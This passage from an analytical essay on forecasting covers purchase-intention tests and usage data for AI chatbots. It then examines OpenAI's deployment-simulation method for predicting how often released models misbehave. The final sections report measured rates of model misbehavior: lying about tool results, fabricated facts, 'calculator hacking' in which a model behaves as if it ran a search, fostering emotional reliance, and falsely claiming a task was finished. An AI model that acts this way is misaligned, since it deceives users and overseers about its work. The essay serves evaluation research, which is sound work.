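Launch plans go wrong often enough for the difference to matter. A Nielsen study of 600 launches found that a third failed because of insufficient marketing support, according to HispanicAd's *Three Common Causes of Innovation Failure*, which reproduces a Nielsen report. But when a forecast depends on a launch plan, the vendor can always blame disappointing sales on the client's advertising. Adjusting the forecast to reflect the actual launch is convincing only if someone measured awareness and availability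 afterward and put those numbers into the original formula without changing anything else.

Urban and Katz also reported that 63% of the products tested with ASSESSOR passed, and that 66% of those then succeeded in a test market. Most products that fail such a test have no market outcome to check, because companies rarely go on to sell them.

Without those outcomes, the 66% success rate among products that passed doesn't show how good the screen was. If all 37 would have failed, ASSESSOR passed every product that would have succeeded and stopped nearly two-thirds of those that would have failed. If about 24 of the 37 would have succeeded, their success rate would have matched that of the products that passed, and the company would have done as well by choosing at random.

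When companies launched products that BASES had judged "not ready," 80% of the products failed, according to the Nielsen report. This suggests that a bad result has some predictive value, but the launched products are not a random sample of those judged "not ready." Their makers may have had good reasons to expect success despite the test, in which case the other products would have done even worse if launched. Or the makers may have been careless, and the failures may be due as much to poor launches as to the products themselves.

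*The ASSESSOR Pre-Test Market Evaluation System* (1983) reports the more impressive result that ASSESSOR helped cut the failure rate in test markets by almost half and saved 100 client firms an estimated $120 million. By then, Management Decision Systems had applied it to 450 products. Urban and Silk, who developed the method, helped write the paper, as did Gerald Katz, who worked for Management Decision Systems. Katz also coauthored the validation study, so people with a stake in ASSESSOR produced the main evidence for it.

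The test market is itself a kind of pre-release test, so the validation compares ASSESSOR's forecast with a better forecast. Urban and Katz were more cautious about relying on ASSESSOR alone than Lilien and colleagues were. They identified some conditions under which a company could skip the test market, but recommended using both procedures in all but exceptional cases.

### Intentions against past sales

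A corrected forecast may still be less accurate than one that needs no survey. The simplest such forecast is the previous-rate baseline, which assumes that the same share of people will buy this year as last year. Armstrong and colleagues tested whether intentions could predict sales of existing products more accurately than this baseline, using one data set on French car purchases, two on American car purchases and one on American wireless telephone subscriptions.

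They tried four ways of correcting intentions, all of which use purchases from the previous period:

- "Multiple intender groups" applies the last conversion rate for each answer to the people who give that answer now.
- "Intenders and nonintenders" does the same with only two groups, which gives up some detail but makes each rate more reliable.
- "Average intentions" turns every answer into a probability, takes the average and subtracts the last period's bias. If the average was 25% last year and 20% of people bought, the bias was five points, so an average of 27% this year gives a forecast of 22%.
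- "Adjusted average intentions" also allows intenders and nonintenders to change their minds at different rates.

The two-group method uses Juster's identity to forecast sales, combining this year's shares of intenders and non-intenders with the rates at which each group bought last year. The forecast is therefore wrong when those rates change, for instance because incomes rise.

The table gives each method's average error as a fraction of the error from assuming no change, so 0.67 means the error was a third smaller.

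| Method | US cars, 1987–89 | US cars, 1961–65 | French cars, 1978–87 | US wireless, 1993–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation of past sales | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Multiple intender groups | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.59–0.72 |
| Intenders and nonintenders | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.78 |
| Average intentions | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.66–0.82 |
| Adjusted average intentions | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.71 |
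| Combination of the methods | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.59–0.74 |
| Number of forecasts | 3 | 4 | 10 | 48 |

(The wireless figures are ranges because the researchers asked about four different periods, from two months to a year. Subscriptions were growing, so the extrapolation there added half of the past trend.)

Every method beat extrapolation in every data set, and combining their forecasts with equal weights cut the error by about a third on average. The gain could be small in absolute terms. About 20% of the French households bought a car each year, and assuming no change was wrong by only 0.66 percentage points, or 3.3% of the number of buyers. The combined forecast reduced that error to 2.3%. The car results also come from just 17 forecasts, and the 48 wireless forecasts all come from one market over the same four years.

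An earlier study, *The Accuracy of the Conference Board's Buying Plans Index* (Lee, Elango and Schnaars, 1997), found that past sales predicted better than intentions. It used intentions to buy cars and houses from surveys by the Conference Board, an American business research group. Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the conflict by swapping methods. Past sales still predicted better when they applied one of their own methods to the earlier data, and intentions still predicted better when they applied the earlier study's method to their own data, so the disagreement comes from the data.

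Armstrong and colleagues suspected problems with the Conference Board's question, which offered only "yes", "no" and "maybe", and with its sample. About 3,000 households answered each month, and only a small share of them would buy a house or car within six months. The sales figures came from industry sources, not from the people surveyed. The newer data tracked purchases by the same people who stated intentions, which could have made intentions look more accurate, partly because asking people about a purchase can make them more likely to buy. But when they checked the wireless forecasts against sales figures from other sources, intentions still did better.

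Small samples can't be the whole explanation either, since each wireless survey asked only 100 people about each period. Armstrong and colleagues said they could not be certain of the cause and called for more research. Because there is only one study on each side, a company should compare its own past forecasts with the previous-rate baseline before paying for another survey.

### A range instead of a single number

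The adjusted method in the table comes from Bemmaor (1995), in *Predicting Behavior from Intention-to-buy Measures*. Bemmaor's model can also produce an upper and a lower bound on the share of people who will buy, using only the intention survey. Armstrong and colleagues write the model roughly as follows:

share who buy = average true intention × [1 + (n − i) × d × q]

Here n is the chance that a nonintender forms a new intention after the survey, i is the same chance for an intender, d is the spread of people's intentions, and q is the share of true nonintenders. "True" intentions are the model's estimates from people's survey answers.

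Nobody knows n or i before the launch, but both are probabilities, so the difference between them must be between −1 and 1. Putting in those two extremes gives the bounds on the share of people who buy. If the average true intention is 20%, d is 0.3 and q is 75%, that share must be between 15.5% and 24.5%. A company that needs 30% of people to buy can therefore drop the product, but one that needs 20% still can't tell whether enough people will buy.

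Bemmaor found the bounds consistent with the actual share of buyers in several datasets, and Armstrong and colleagues say they hold for many existing consumer products. The formula accounts for people who change their minds, but not for whether people have heard of the product or whether it is available to them. Purchases of a new product that most people never hear about could easily fall below the lower bound.

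### New products and private data

Armstrong and colleagues drew no conclusion about new products, where companies most need help, because all their methods need data on earlier sales. In 2002 Kahn asked marketing managers how accurate their forecasts for new products had been, and the average answer was 58%. O'Reilly's *New Product Forecasting Benchmarks* gives the averages by type of product: 72% for cost improvements, 65% for product improvements, 63% for additions to an existing line, 54% for existing products in new markets, 47% for products in a category new to the company and 40% for products new to the world.

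These figures cover all kinds of forecasting, including guesswork, and they depend on managers' own reports of how accurate their forecasts were. If managers tend to forget their worst failures, the true figures are lower. It still makes sense that accuracy falls as the number of similar past products shrinks.

Once a product is on sale, a company can base its forecast on early purchases instead of intentions. Wright and Stern (2015), in *Forecasting New Product Trial with Analogous Series*, did this with a single multiplier. They calculated what share of a product's first-year triers had usually bought it by week 13 in earlier launches. If that share were 40%, and 2% of people had tried a new product by week 13, the forecast for the year would be 5%. In 12 national launches, these forecasts were wrong by an average of 13%, compared with 27% to 30% for three standard statistical models. On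 34 more datasets, all on doctors' prescriptions of new drugs, the multiplier's error was 43% lower than the best model's.

The method required no information about the product or its marketing, only a suitable reference class. Trial grew faster in small, controlled test markets than in national launches, so Wright and Stern had to calculate separate multipliers for each. The method also required 13 weeks of sales data, so its forecasts came too late to help decide whether to launch.

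For that decision, the best source of conversion rates is a large private database. BASES combines five measures of consumers' responses with the manufacturer's marketing plan, and manufacturers use it to decide whether to launch and how much to produce. In a 1986 brochure, SAMI/Burke, which then sold BASES, claimed that 90% of its forecasts in more than 200 cases had come within 20% of actual sales volume, and more than half within 10%, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. A forecast within 20% has a factor error of at most 1.25. If the claim is accurate, BASES forecasts were much more accurate than those managers described to Kahn.

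To judge that claim, an outsider would need to know how SAMI/Burke chose the 200 cases and whether it adjusted the forecasts for the marketing that took place. In the ASSESSOR validation, this adjustment alone reduced the standard deviation by 44%. NIQ, which now sells BASES, advertises that only BASES has the in-house data to model how people's answers turn into purchases. If so, nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation.

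The closest thing to an independent check came in 2016, when BASES completed an audit by the Marketing Accountability Standards Board (MASB), an American industry forum. Daily Research News reported in *Nielsen BASES Forecasting Model Complete MASB Audit* (2016) that it was the first sales-forecasting model of its kind to do so. The audit took about ten months, according to a MASB presentation (2017). The audit compares a measure with ten ideal characteristics. These include predicting outcomes accurately, having the same meaning across categories and cultures, and being open to independent audit, according to the Marketing Dictionary's *Marketing Metric Accountability Protocol (MMAP)*.

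MASB's chief executive praised Nielsen for its leadership in transparency, but only MASB members can see the audit's results. The public knows that BASES completed the audit but not how large its forecast errors were. MASB also works closely with the companies it audits. In February 2017, an employee of Nielsen and an employee of MSW•ARS Research, another company whose measure MASB had audited the year before, jointly presented one of MASB's own projects (Findley and Tsvetkov, *Brand Investment & Valuation (BIV) Project Review & Status*). That doesn't show that the audit was lenient, but outsiders can't check without seeing the results.

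## What people use AI systems for, compared with what was expected

Use is the outcome most like a purchase, but it is harder to count. A shopper either buys a cereal or doesn't, while someone who opens a chatbot account may ask one question and never return, or may come back forty times a day with work emails, recipes and worries about a marriage. A forecast of use therefore has to cover both how much people will use a system and what they will use it for. The mix of uses matters for safety because it changes the expected harm in the harm formula, even when the model stays the same.

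### Intending to use a technology

Researchers who study information systems also ask people about their intentions, often using the technology acceptance model. Fred Davis developed it in the 1980s from the theory of reasoned action, which is also the basis for much of the research on purchase intentions. In the model, people intend to use a system because they believe it would help them do their job (perceived usefulness) and would take little effort (perceived ease of use), and this intention leads them to use it. To test the model, researchers ask people to rate statements such as "I would find this system useful" and check how well the ratings predict their intentions and how much they use the system.

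How well people's intention to use a system predicts their use depends on how researchers measure use. In 2012 Wu and Du compared three measures: actual usage, which the system records; reported usage, which is how much people say they use it; and assessed usage, which is people's rating of how heavily they use it. Intention correlated most strongly with assessed usage and least with actual usage. One likely reason is that people often rate their intentions and their use on the same questionnaire, so anyone who tends to give high ratings gives them to both. Wu and Du concluded that intention is not a good surrogate for use. They also found that beliefs about a system correlated much more strongly with intention than with use, so a survey that explains people's intentions well can still predict their behavior poorly.

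Other researchers have found that intention has no influence on use. *Rethinking the Intention to Behavior Link in Information Technology Use*, a meta-analysis, attributes the mixed results partly to differences between studies, including the kind of technology and whether people had a choice about using it. Lack of choice is a particular problem with AI at work, because an employee whose company builds a chatbot into its email program may use it every day without having intended to.

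### Predicting use from what AI can do

The closest thing to a scored forecast of AI use is economists' exposure scores, which rate occupations and tasks by how much AI is likely to affect them. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared four sets of these scores with how American workers later used AI. Three of the four sets date from 2018 to 2021, before ChatGPT's release.

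The comparison uses a survey of about 5,000 people, repeated four times between August 2025 and May 2026. Bick and colleagues asked workers for their occupation, showed them its ten most important tasks according to a government database, and asked which of these they did and which they used AI for. If 40 of 100 workers who prepare reports use AI to do so, the adoption rate for that task is 40%.

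Exposure scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, and between 7% and 44% across tasks. For a single score, 53% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.73 and 5% to one of about 0.22. The best score put occupations in roughly the right order, and the worst was nearly useless. The scores can be judged only on how well they rank occupations and tasks, because they don't predict a rate of adoption that could turn out too high or too low.

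Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than exposure scores predicted, perhaps because of modest technical skills or rules about private data, while workers with a lot of autonomy used it more. A 2024 survey of German workers, which Bick and colleagues cite, also found that exposure scores predicted use only moderately well.

Even perfect exposure scores would leave much of the difference in people's AI use unexplained, because everyone doing a given task gets the same score. Two in five tasks had adoption rates above 20%, but none had a rate above 70%, so people doing much the same work differed in whether they used AI for it.

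### What the usage records contain

Some chatbot companies publish summaries of how people use their products. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sorted messages by topic and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of use, while computer programming made up a relatively small share. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*, the sample was about 1.1 million conversations, and software sorted the messages so that no person read them. The sample covered only consumer accounts. The people left out included business customers, users under 18, anyone not logged in and anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, according to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*.

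Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) instead sorts conversations with Claude by what they produce, such as an explanation or a document. It covers ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks. A third large record, Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, comes from outside the companies. An opt-in panel of Americans shared a year of ChatGPT conversations with researchers, who sorted them by subject.

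| Record | Sample | Unit | Largest or selected shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | Consumer ChatGPT accounts, May 2024 to June 2025 | Messages | Practical guidance 29%, seeking information 24%, writing about 24% |
| Anthropic | Claude chat and Cowork, spring 2026 | Conversations | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11% |
| Rutgers University | 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations by 65,689 US adults, July 2025 to June 2026 | Conversations | Mainly health 10.2%, involving politics, government or law 7.8% |

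These shares can't be compared directly because the studies use different categories. A question about what a blood test result means could be classified as information in the ChatGPT study, explanations in Anthropic's and health in the Rutgers one. Use also differs by product. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five chatbot platforms, seeking information made up 63.3% of use on Perplexity, which is designed for search, and 34.2% on ChatGPT. The ChatGPT figure is ten points higher than the company's own, which came from a different sample and classifier.

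Outsiders can't check the companies' figures against the original logs. *We still don't know how people are really using AI* quotes Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, as saying that "there is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which combined 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets. The companies have far more conversations, and the Observatory's 5,000 users are not a random sample. The Rutgers panel is much larger, but it too includes only people who agreed to share their conversations.

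Independent researchers also often use AI companies' categories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan with the same title as OpenAI's study, takes three of its four sets of labels from company reports. This makes its results comparable with the companies' results, but any flaw in the companies' categories affects both.

### Self-reports and logs

Surveys cover people who never use a given company's product, and people who don't use AI at all, but respondents may not describe their own use accurately. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a thesis from Delft, compared survey answers with donated ChatGPT histories and found that self-reports gave a workable signal of how much people used it. However, the thesis compared groups and didn't link anyone's answers to their own history, so people who overstated their use could have canceled out people who understated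 it.

Surveys and logs barely agree on what people do with AI. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with task shares from the logs of ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, and every correlation between two of the four sources was below 0.4. *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks* (Voss, 2026) reports that the lowest correlation between the survey and a company's logs was 0.10. The companies' logs also disagree with each other, and the survey and the logs cover different people, so the low correlations may not mean that workers are wrong about what they use AI for.

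Bick and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to how software classifies the chats. The government database defines tasks by their purpose within a job, so a lawyer who asks ChatGPT to tighten a paragraph is drafting a legal document, while a scientist who asks for the same thing is writing up research. The classifier usually has no information about who is asking, so it files both under "Edit written materials or documents". More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were assigned to that task, although only 2.4% of workers have an occupation that includes it. The ten most common tasks made up 46% to 61% of use in the logs, compared with 22% in the survey.

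Anthropic avoided part of this problem by linking about 9,700 users' survey answers to a sample of their sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes the difference to managers using Claude for things other than managing. A developer could therefore know which professions would buy its product and still be wrong about what they would use it for.

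Self-reports also overstate how much most people use AI. PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI* describes a study of more than 14 million website visits in which AI accounted for less than 1% of most people's browsing. Browsing histories don't capture use through phone apps, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

### Therapy and companionship

In 2025 a ranking in the Harvard Business Review, drawn from online posts, put therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI. The logs point the other way. Chatterji and colleagues found that self-expression had a relatively small share of ChatGPT use, and United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* lists "AI is our therapist or companion" among its myths. In the Rutgers data, 22% of conversations concerned health when a classifier read every one, and a fifth of these were for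 emotional support. That is about 4.4% of all conversations. (The figure is approximate, because the project's summary calls emotional support the largest kind of health conversation but gives symptom questions a bigger share.)

People post about experiences that seem remarkable, so ranking uses of a chatbot by number of posts can give a different order from ranking them by number of users. Suppose that 6,000 of 10,000 users get help with writing and 300 get emotional support. If one in 6,000 of the people who got writing help posts about it, and one in 100 of those who got support does, there will be one post about writing and three about support, although 20 times as many people used the chatbot for writing.

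The logs have sampling problems too. The ChatGPT study left out teenagers and couldn't cover companionship apps such as Character.AI. Without correction, donated logs could be skewed in the other direction and exaggerate how intimate people's conversations are. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 Character.AI users who donated their chat histories were more likely than the other participants to be single and to disclose personal things to the chatbot. The researchers corrected for this with a statistical model of who donates.

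The way uses are divided into categories also affects their ranking. Suppose writing makes up 24% of use and emotional support 4%. If writing is split into twelve categories of 2% each, such as cover letters and wedding speeches, emotional support ranks above all of them. Some conversations also fit two categories. For example, a request for help writing to a boss about sick leave concerns both work and health. The Rutgers researchers found that health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, but when a classifier looked for health in every conversation, the share was more than twice as high.

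Classifiers also make mistakes, which distort the measured shares of small categories the most. The classifier used for *ShareChat* matched the researchers' own labels 82% of the time. Suppose that 2% of conversations are about emotional support, and that a classifier identifies 80% of these but wrongly labels 3% of the others as emotional support. The measured share will be 4.5% (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.03), more than twice the true share.

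Even if every conversation is labeled correctly, the measured share of each use depends on whether researchers count people, conversations, messages or time. In a hypothetical example, 100 people each have ten ordinary conversations a week, with four messages in each. Ten of these people also each have two conversations a week about their feelings, with 30 messages in each. Emotional support then involves 10% of people, 2% of conversations and 13% of messages. If each emotional support message takes twice as long as an ordinary one, emotional support accounts for 23% of the time.

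Many people can use chatbots for a purpose that accounts for only a small share of messages. About one in six American adults say they use chatbots for information about mental health symptoms or ways of coping, according to a KFF figure in Insurance Journal's *6 in 10 New Jerseyans Want Regulations Around AI and Mental Health* (2026). That can be true even if such conversations are only a few percent of the total. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports that just over 5% of ChatGPT messages are about health, but that one user in four asks about it each week. At the mid-2025 rate of about 26 messages per user a week, those who ask about health would send an average of about five messages about it each week.

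Conversations are a particularly inconsistent unit for measuring use, because counting them gives a long-running exchange in which someone confides in a chatbot the same weight as a request for a synonym. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, whose conversations lasted an average of 16.6 hours, presumably because some people returned to the same one for weeks. The average was 0.4 hours among the 300 heaviest users in WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations.

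Heavy users also use chatbots differently from light users. In an OpenAI and MIT study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), casual conversation and small talk was the main category whose share grew as people used the chatbot more. Measuring use by messages or time therefore gives this category more weight than counting users does.

The ranking is a poor guide to how much people use chatbots for therapy and companionship, and the logs show that most use is more mundane. But a small share can still be a large number of messages, since 1% of ChatGPT's 18 billion weekly messages is 180 million.

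### How use changes after launch

Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the share of ChatGPT messages that sought information rose from 14% to 24%. The previous-rate baseline, which assumes that the share stays the same, would have been off by a factor of 1.7 after one year.

A change like this can happen without anyone changing their habits. If existing users kept seeking information in 14% of their messages, and an equal number of messages came from new users who did so in 34%, the overall share would be 24%. The mix of users did change. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 44% of American adults used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier, and OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the gap between men and women shrank as use spread beyond early adopters. Anthropic describes its early adopters as highly technical and says that its newest users bring tasks from lower-paid work.

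Individuals also find new uses for AI. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users applied AI to more of their tasks, and that workers whose jobs included tasks commonly done with AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks. These findings fit the explanation that once people have learned to use AI, applying it to other tasks takes less effort. But the evidence is mostly correlational, and keen users may simply try everything sooner.

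New features can change how people do the same task. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, has a single human prompt. In the OpenAI and MIT study, participants who had an engaging voice mode and could talk about anything were more likely to make small talk, and less likely to ask factual questions, than those in the other conditions. The effect of price is harder to isolate because the overall ChatGPT shares combine free and paid accounts, and a price cut brings in new users while also changing what existing users can afford to do.

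Some changes in use follow the calendar. Personal use of Claude rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A one-week pilot in February would have missed nearly all of these tax questions. Earlier editions of Anthropic's index used seven-day samples, so they could have missed similar seasonal changes.

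Automated traffic can also look like a change in how people use AI systems. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found large spikes in the number of WildChat users and conversations after September 2024, which coincided with a surge of near-identical messages that looked automated. Filtering out these messages more than halved the spikes, but the numbers were still suspiciously high, so the researchers left the later data out of their main analysis.

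None of these records compares use with a forecast that the developer published before launch. If any developer has published a forecast that outsiders could score, it has attracted little notice. Writing one wouldn't be hard. A developer could state, for example, that health would be the main subject of 8% to 12% of consumer conversations in the third month after release, and name the classifier it would use. The result would be available within weeks of the end of that month. To be useful, the forecast would also have to be more accurate than the previous-rate baseline.

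### Which uses the tests cover

A developer that averages a model's scores on ten benchmarks gives each benchmark equal weight, regardless of how often people use the model for the kind of task it tests.

The same test results can rank two models differently, depending on how much weight each type of task gets. Suppose model A scores 95 on computing tasks and 74 on everything else, while model B scores 80 on both. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude conversations in February 2026, according to a comparison of company reports in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). With that weight, A averages 81 and B averages 80. If computing were only 5% of use, as it might be on a general consumer chatbot, A would average 75 and B would still average 80.

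The companies' reports don't show how common some subjects are, so testers can't use them to decide how much weight those subjects should get. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* notes that the reports don't estimate political content. The Rutgers researchers did, and 53% of the political conversations they found were about the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, compared with 43% about society at large. A test of political even-handedness limited to public controversies would therefore miss more than half of these conversations. Accuracy also matters more than balance for personal questions such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit.

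Health tests have a similar gap. Only about a quarter of the health conversations in the Rutgers data were the classic question about a symptom or condition, the kind that most resembles a medical exam. Tests built from exam questions measure little of how a model responds to someone who wants comfort, or to a parent asking about a child. Single-question tests also cover only the first exchange, while many real conversations go on much longer. A typical blog post, for example, took 13 rounds.

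In the Rutgers data, users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations and referred to a source other than the chatbot in only 0.36%. These figures are lower limits on how often users checked answers, because some may have checked elsewhere without mentioning it. Still, the logs contain little evidence that people check doubtful answers, as testers sometimes assume they will. A test depends on that assumption if it passes a wrong answer because the answer came with advice to consult other sources.

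Dangerous requests may be too rare to appear in usage statistics. If developers weighted tests only by how common each use is, tests for help with weapons would get almost no weight. Developers need usage shares to estimate how often ordinary failures will happen, but they also need to judge severity separately to decide which rare uses to test.

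## Forecasting how often a released model will misbehave

Developers don't seem to publish forecasts of use that outsiders can score, but OpenAI has published forecasts of behavior along with the outcomes. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimated how often the company's models would misbehave, then measured how often they did. Their method, deployment simulation, replays real past conversations through an unreleased model, so testers don't have to guess what people will ask.

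### The five steps

Suppose a company is about to replace an old chatbot model with a new one. Researchers first draw a random sample of messages that users sent to the old model. They then delete everything that came after each sampled message in its conversation, including the old model's reply.

The new model then writes the missing reply in a setting as close as possible to the real product. Because it writes only one reply and no user responds, the simulation can't show a conversation going wrong gradually as the user and the model react to each other. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

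In the third step, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking, and the researchers add any it finds to their list. In the fourth step, they finalize the grading instructions for each kind, and another language model uses them to grade every reply. If it flags 20 of 200,000 replies as hateful, the forecast is 10 hateful replies per 100,000.

In the fifth step, after the release, the same grader applies the same instructions to the new model's real replies. The researchers then compare the resulting rate with the one they forecast, which can show that the forecast was wrong.

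### What the simulation got right

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. This gave them three launches to forecast. Eleven of the 20 categories of misbehavior were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concerned honesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

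The sample excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The results may not hold for those parts of ChatGPT's traffic.

For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that error rates on such prompts are not representative of average traffic. Still, one might expect a new model that fails on more of them than the old one to misbehave more often in average traffic too.

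In the best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted whether the real rate of a disallowed-content category would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts, counting only rates that changed by at least 1.5×. These figures pool all three launches, although the forum post that summarizes *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* credits them to the GPT-5.4 study. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right in 84% of cases with changes of at least 1.5×.

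Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change at every launch, and the researchers counted each of these ties as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 out of 10 directions right and the prompts got 7. The simulation also had no advantage on small changes. In the 14 cases where the real rate moved by less than 1.5×, it got 8 directions right and the prompts got 9.

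Before release, a developer knows only which rates the simulation predicts will change. The published rates can also be used to check those predictions. The simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5× in 12 of the 27 disallowed-content cases. The direction was right in 10 of them, and in 7 the real rate moved by at least that much. Both errors in direction came from GPT-5.2, where the simulation forecast a fall in all nine categories but the real rate rose in three.

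The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares 60 forecasts with the actual rates, covering 20 categories at three launches. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which measures errors as ratios. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 15 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would have been 10 or 22.5.

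A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others. Any method that predicts that fabricated facts will be common and extremism rare will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

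### Losing to the previous rate

That assumption is the previous-rate baseline, which is also used to judge forecasts of car sales. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than this baseline for GPT-5.4, but it wasn't. The table shows seven of the 20 categories, in incidents per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Simulation's forecast | Previous rate (GPT-5.2) | Observed (GPT-5.4) |
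|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

"Lying about tools" means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. "Emotional reliance" means encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot in a harmful way. In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

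The planned test scored each forecast by how surprising it made the observed count:

score = −[k × ln(p) + (1 − k) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate, k is the observed rate, and a lower score is better. Being wrong by a given factor adds about 100 times as much to the score at a rate of 300 per 100,000 as at 3 per 100,000, so the common categories largely determine the average. The simulation's large advantage on lying about tools and its large disadvantage on fabricated facts almost canceled out. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

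The simulation scored better than the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the simulation about two times in three.

The simulation's factor error was smaller than the previous-rate baseline's in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate had changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI emphasizes the first group, which is reasonable because a developer most needs warning of large changes. But the baseline uses the previous rate as its forecast, so its factor error equals the size of the change. The first group therefore consists of exactly the categories where the baseline was wrong by at least 1.5×, and nobody can identify those categories before launch.

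The better argument for the simulation is that the baseline can never predict a change, or a kind of misbehavior that the last model didn't have. The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. But it also forecast that calculator hacking would fall to about a sixth of its previous rate, and that rate more than tripled. Before the launch, a developer would have had no obvious way to tell which forecast to believe.

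The simulation forecast the rates of disallowed content better than Challenging Prompts did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). To turn the prompts into a forecast, the researchers fitted a line for each category relating earlier models' scores on the prompts to their real misbehavior rates, with only three models to learn from. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, and the line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

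### Forecasts that changed after release

OpenAI says in its summary that it registered its GPT-5.4 predictions in advance. The researchers filed a set of forecasts, along with the rules for scoring them, on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20. They say nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so the April forecasts were blind, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

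Williams and colleagues report results for both sets of forecasts. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the launch, were more accurate than the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64). The April forecasts were more accurate in 12 (p = 0.20), but that comparison contained a copying error. It listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous rate look like a much worse predictor than it was. Correcting the error reduced the April count to 11 and raised the p-value to 0.66.

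The researchers also corrected a mistake in the forecasts from Challenging Prompts after they had seen the outcomes. This reduced the number of categories in which the simulation forecast more accurately from eight of nine to six. They say the simulation's remaining advantage should not count as confirmation of their hypothesis, even though its p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Both corrections went against the simulation, and the paper reports them openly, so none of this suggests that anyone tuned the forecasts to fit. But the corrections show that one wrong number can easily change the verdict when there are only 20 categories and a few dominate the score. The Decoder's article *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% but not the failure to beat the previous rate.

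### Where the errors came from

A forecast made this way can fail because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulated setting differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running one more simulation after the launch, in which GPT-5.4 replied again to conversations that people had actually had with GPT-5.4. The forecast's total error is then the product of two ratios:

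forecast ÷ outcome = (forecast ÷ rerun) × (rerun ÷ outcome)

The forecast and the rerun use the same model and the same simulated setting, so the first ratio shows the effect of the changed conversations. The rerun and the outcome use the same kind of conversations, so the second ratio shows the effect of the setting. If the forecast is 10, the rerun gives 20 and the outcome is 60, the conversations account for a factor of two and the setting for a factor of three. The two effects can also cancel. If the forecast is 10, the rerun gives 30 and the outcome is 10, the forecast is exactly right even though the conversations and the setting each had a threefold effect.

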